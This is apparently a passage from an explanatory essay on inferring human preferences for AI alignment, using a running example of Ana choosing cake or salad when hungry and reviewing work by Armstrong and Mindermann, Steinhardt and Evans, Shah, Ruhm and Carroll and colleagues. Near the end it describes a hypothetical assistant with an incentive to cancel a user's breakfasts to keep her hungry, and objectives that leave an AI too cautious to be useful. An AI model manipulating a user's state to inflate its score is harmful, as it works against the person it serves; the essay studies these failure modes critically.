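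A sensible pair of reward and planner probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Their evidence includes the fact that cultures and individuals disagree about what is rational, and that even one person can change her mind about it. They show that for any sensible pair, reversing both the reward and the planner gives a pair of about the same complexity. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues her goals fairly well from someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them fairly badly.

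These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since an artificial one could give the sensible pair a very short code. They also don't rule out learning what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they presumably already share some of these assumptions.

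### What hunger does to the goal

Even after we exclude the silly pairs, at least three sensible accounts of Ana's lunches remain. Hunger might change what she wants, so that cake is the better lunch for her on hungry days. It might reveal what she wants. Perhaps she always wants cake but orders salad when she is fed to impress her colleagues, and hunger makes her stop caring what they think. Or it might interfere, so that she wants salad every day but can't resist cake when she is hungry.

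| Effect of hunger | Lunch she wants when hungry | Lunch she wants when fed | When she makes a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes her goal | Cake | Salad | Never |
| Reveals her goal | Cake | Cake | When fed |
| Interferes with her goal | Salad | Salad | When hungry |

All three accounts predict the same lunches, but someone who orders for Ana should act differently under each. If hunger changes her goal, he should find out whether she is hungry. If hunger reveals her goal, he should always order cake, and if it interferes with her goal, he should always order salad. Under Stigler and Becker's account, she always wants relief from hunger and cake provides more of it on an empty stomach, so he should find out whether she is hungry, just as he would if her goal changed.

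A state-dependent utility function fits her behaviour perfectly if $u(\text{cake})$ is above $u(\text{salad})$ on days when she is hungry and below it on days when she isn't. If we take that function to describe what she wants, we assume that hunger changes her goal.

### Alice's unfinished paper

A wrong assumption about people's errors can lead to a confident but false conclusion about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing gives her a reward $R$ that we want to infer, and each day's delay lowers her utility by a tiny amount. She waits until the last possible day to do the work.

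People often put off things they care about, whereas a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Doing the work is worth $-1$ to her, and finishing is worth 2.4 a day later. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, working today is worth $-1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2$, while working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3$. She therefore waits, and makes the same comparison each morning until the ninth day, when she can no longer wait and does the work. Without discounting, working would be worth $-1 + 2.4 = 1.4$, so she clearly cares about the paper.

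Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice's choices. One assumed that she chose the best action apart from random noise, and the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After she had put the task off for six days, the noise-only model gave a very high probability that it was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, that model's estimate of $R$ only returned to about where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy. The model with discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care about the task.

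Testing a model's predictions doesn't always reveal this kind of error. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100, a model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but slightly wrong details might predict less accurately.

We could make the same mistake about Ana's diet. If she keeps resolving to give up cake but keeps eating it when hungry, and we assume she makes only random errors, we will infer that her resolution is unimportant. Adding hunger to her utility function improves the forecasts, but it still implies that cake is what she wants on hungry days. To represent her choice as a lapse, we have to put hunger into the planner instead.

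### Learning the errors from data

If we can't write down people's biases, a machine might be able to learn them. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah describes a 2019 paper in which he and his colleagues tried this on simulated behaviour, using a neural network as the planner and inferring the rewards alongside it. When they trained both only to match the behaviour, they could reproduce it, but the inferred rewards were essentially arbitrary. Pursuing those rewards produced about zero true reward on average, the same as pursuing a random goal.

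Shah's team got further by assuming that the planner stays the same across similar tasks and adding one of two other assumptions:

- We know the true rewards in some of the tasks. The network learns the biases there, and we then hold it fixed while inferring the rewards in the remaining tasks.
- People are close to rational. The network first learns to plan perfectly, and then adjusts to match what people do.

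Both assumptions are hard to apply to hunger. To learn how hunger distorts Ana's choices, we would need choices where we already know what she wants. Filan suggests lottery tickets, since under expected utility two tickets are worth twice as much as one. But the experiments on hunger found different effects on food, money and patience, so a bias learned from lottery tickets might not apply to cake. Starting from perfect planning would probably favour the account in which hunger changes her goal, because that account requires no mistakes.

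*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also points out that earlier methods that allow for uncertainty or mistakes assume that a person's way of choosing is fixed over time. We can handle hunger under this assumption by recording it as part of the situation. It is harder to handle a person who is still learning, such as someone who chooses differently after finding out how eating cake on a full stomach makes her feel.

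### Mistakes from limited planning

Some researchers model why people make mistakes instead of treating the mistakes as random noise. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated character that plans only a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. The character can also slip while carrying out a plan, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one.

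In one puzzle, the character wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. As soon as it opened the first door, people watching the video recognised that it wanted the red gem. A model with only random errors instead assigned a higher probability to a yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach. Across 16 such videos, the average judgements of 18 people correlated at 0.87 with those of the limited-planning model, higher than with any alternative.

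This is good evidence that people allow for poor planning when they judge others' goals. It is weaker evidence that we can infer real people's goals this way, because the experimenters chose the character's goals and told the viewers which ones were possible. The models with only random errors also matched people's judgements slightly better for slips in carrying out a plan. Limited planning doesn't obviously explain the cake, since Ana can foresee that she will regret it.

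Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general principle called resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. On this view, we should give more weight to choices people make after thinking longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the principle may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found, because it excludes planners that always do the worst thing. The principle is itself a normative assumption, though a plausible one. It would help us infer what Ana wants if she grabs cake in a hurry and chooses salad when she has time to think, but it would help less if hunger changes her choice however long she thinks.

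### Evidence from dieting

People also do things that suggest they reject some of their own behaviour. *Is Obesity Rational?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how the economist Christopher Ruhm used such actions to compare two models of eating. In the rational model, people weigh the pleasure of food against its price and the future weight gain, so they should rarely try to lose the weight they gain. In the other model, a planning system shares control with an emotional system that responds to food regardless of the long-term results. Many people then end up heavier than they would be if the planning system had full control, and try to lose weight.

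In large American health surveys, the desire to lose weight was widespread among overweight and obese people, rose with body weight, and became more common over time. Heavier people's weight also fluctuated more, as it would if they alternated between overeating and dieting. Ruhm found these patterns hard to reconcile with the rational model.

The evidence favours the view that some eating is a mistake by people's own standards. Wanting to be thinner doesn't show this alone, because someone can want to lose weight and still reasonably value food more. Repeated, costly attempts to diet are better evidence. But dieting is behaviour too, so Christiano's table would already include it, and we need an assumption to treat the diet as the goal and the eating as the lapse. Ruhm's model and Muehlhauser's three-systems proposal both give priority to planning, but for someone with an eating disorder,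 the mistake may be the diet rather than the eating.

### When watching is not enough

Observing more of a person's choices can't always reveal a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones turn out well. An observer sees her choices but not their results.

Suppose a canteen's soup is good half the time and its salad is good 75% of the time, but Ana mistakes a fifth of the bad dishes for good ones. To her, the soup seems good 60% of the time and the salad 80%, so she will choose exactly as an unbiased person would in a canteen where those were the true figures. Biechy and colleagues prove that if this kind of bias stays fixed, an observer can't tell the two people apart from their choices, however long the record.

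If a person has confirmation bias, an observer who can interfere learns more than one who only watches. Confirmation bias here means that the person discounts bad results more as she becomes more confident in an option. The observer arranges for the option to fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. This test doesn't work for every bias, and it isn't known whether watching alone can ever detect confirmation bias.

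Experimenters can test whether hunger changes people's choices by giving them breakfast, but this doesn't show whether hunger changes, reveals or interferes with their goals. Biechy and colleagues' test works because the biased person gets the facts wrong. But hungry Ana may know every relevant fact about the cake and disagree with her fed self only about what matters.

### Which state should count

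If Ana wants different things when hungry and when fed, someone who wants to help her has to decide which preference to follow. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule in 2009. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever her condition and however the options are presented. If Ana chooses cake when hungry and salad when fed, the rule doesn't rank them. If she never chooses a stale sandwich when either is available, it ranks both above the sandwich. Analysts can discard a choice if they have separate evidence that the person misunderstood her options. But choices vary randomly, and almost everyone occasionally picks the worse option, so analysts also have to decide which rare choices to ignore.

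Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give each person a separate reward function for each "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs and emotions. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. They point out that adding her cognitive state to the description of the situation doesn't settle which of her wishes should count. For Ana, $u(x,s)$ gives the value she places on cake when hungry, but doesn't determine whether her hungry or fed self should judge a lunch she eats when hungry.

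One option is to value each outcome by the person's preferences at the time. Suppose Ana values cake at 1.3 when she is hungry. She values salad at 0.8 whether she is hungry or fed, and it is her favourite when she is fed. Over ten lunches, an assistant that maximises her total utility can score 13 by keeping her hungry and 8 by keeping her fed, so it has a reason to cancel her breakfasts. We also can't justify comparing the two totals from her choices, because adding 1 to the utility of every dish on fed days would leave all her choices the same.

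Judging everything by the person's initial state removes this incentive but can lock in a bad starting point. If Ana sets up the assistant while she is hungry, it will keep ordering cake for days when she will be fed. Projection bias makes this worse, because she will underestimate how much her tastes will change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either encourages the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be useful. They are cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

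Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people have finished preferences to infer. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person evaluates the options in several ways, such as by taste and health, weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. Hunger could change how Ana weighs taste against health without changing what she thinks about either. Sometimes she may have no settled way to weigh them, and a utility function would hide this by giving each dish a number anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that a general AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to maximise its user's preferences.

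For similar reasons, some people who work on AI alignment advise against talking about "the human's utility function". There are several ways to model a person, and each can assign her different preferences, but the phrase suggests that only one answer is correct. They recommend describing what someone values together with the method used to infer it. For Ana, this would mean stating which of her choices we used, how hungry she was when she made them, and which ones we treated as mistakes.
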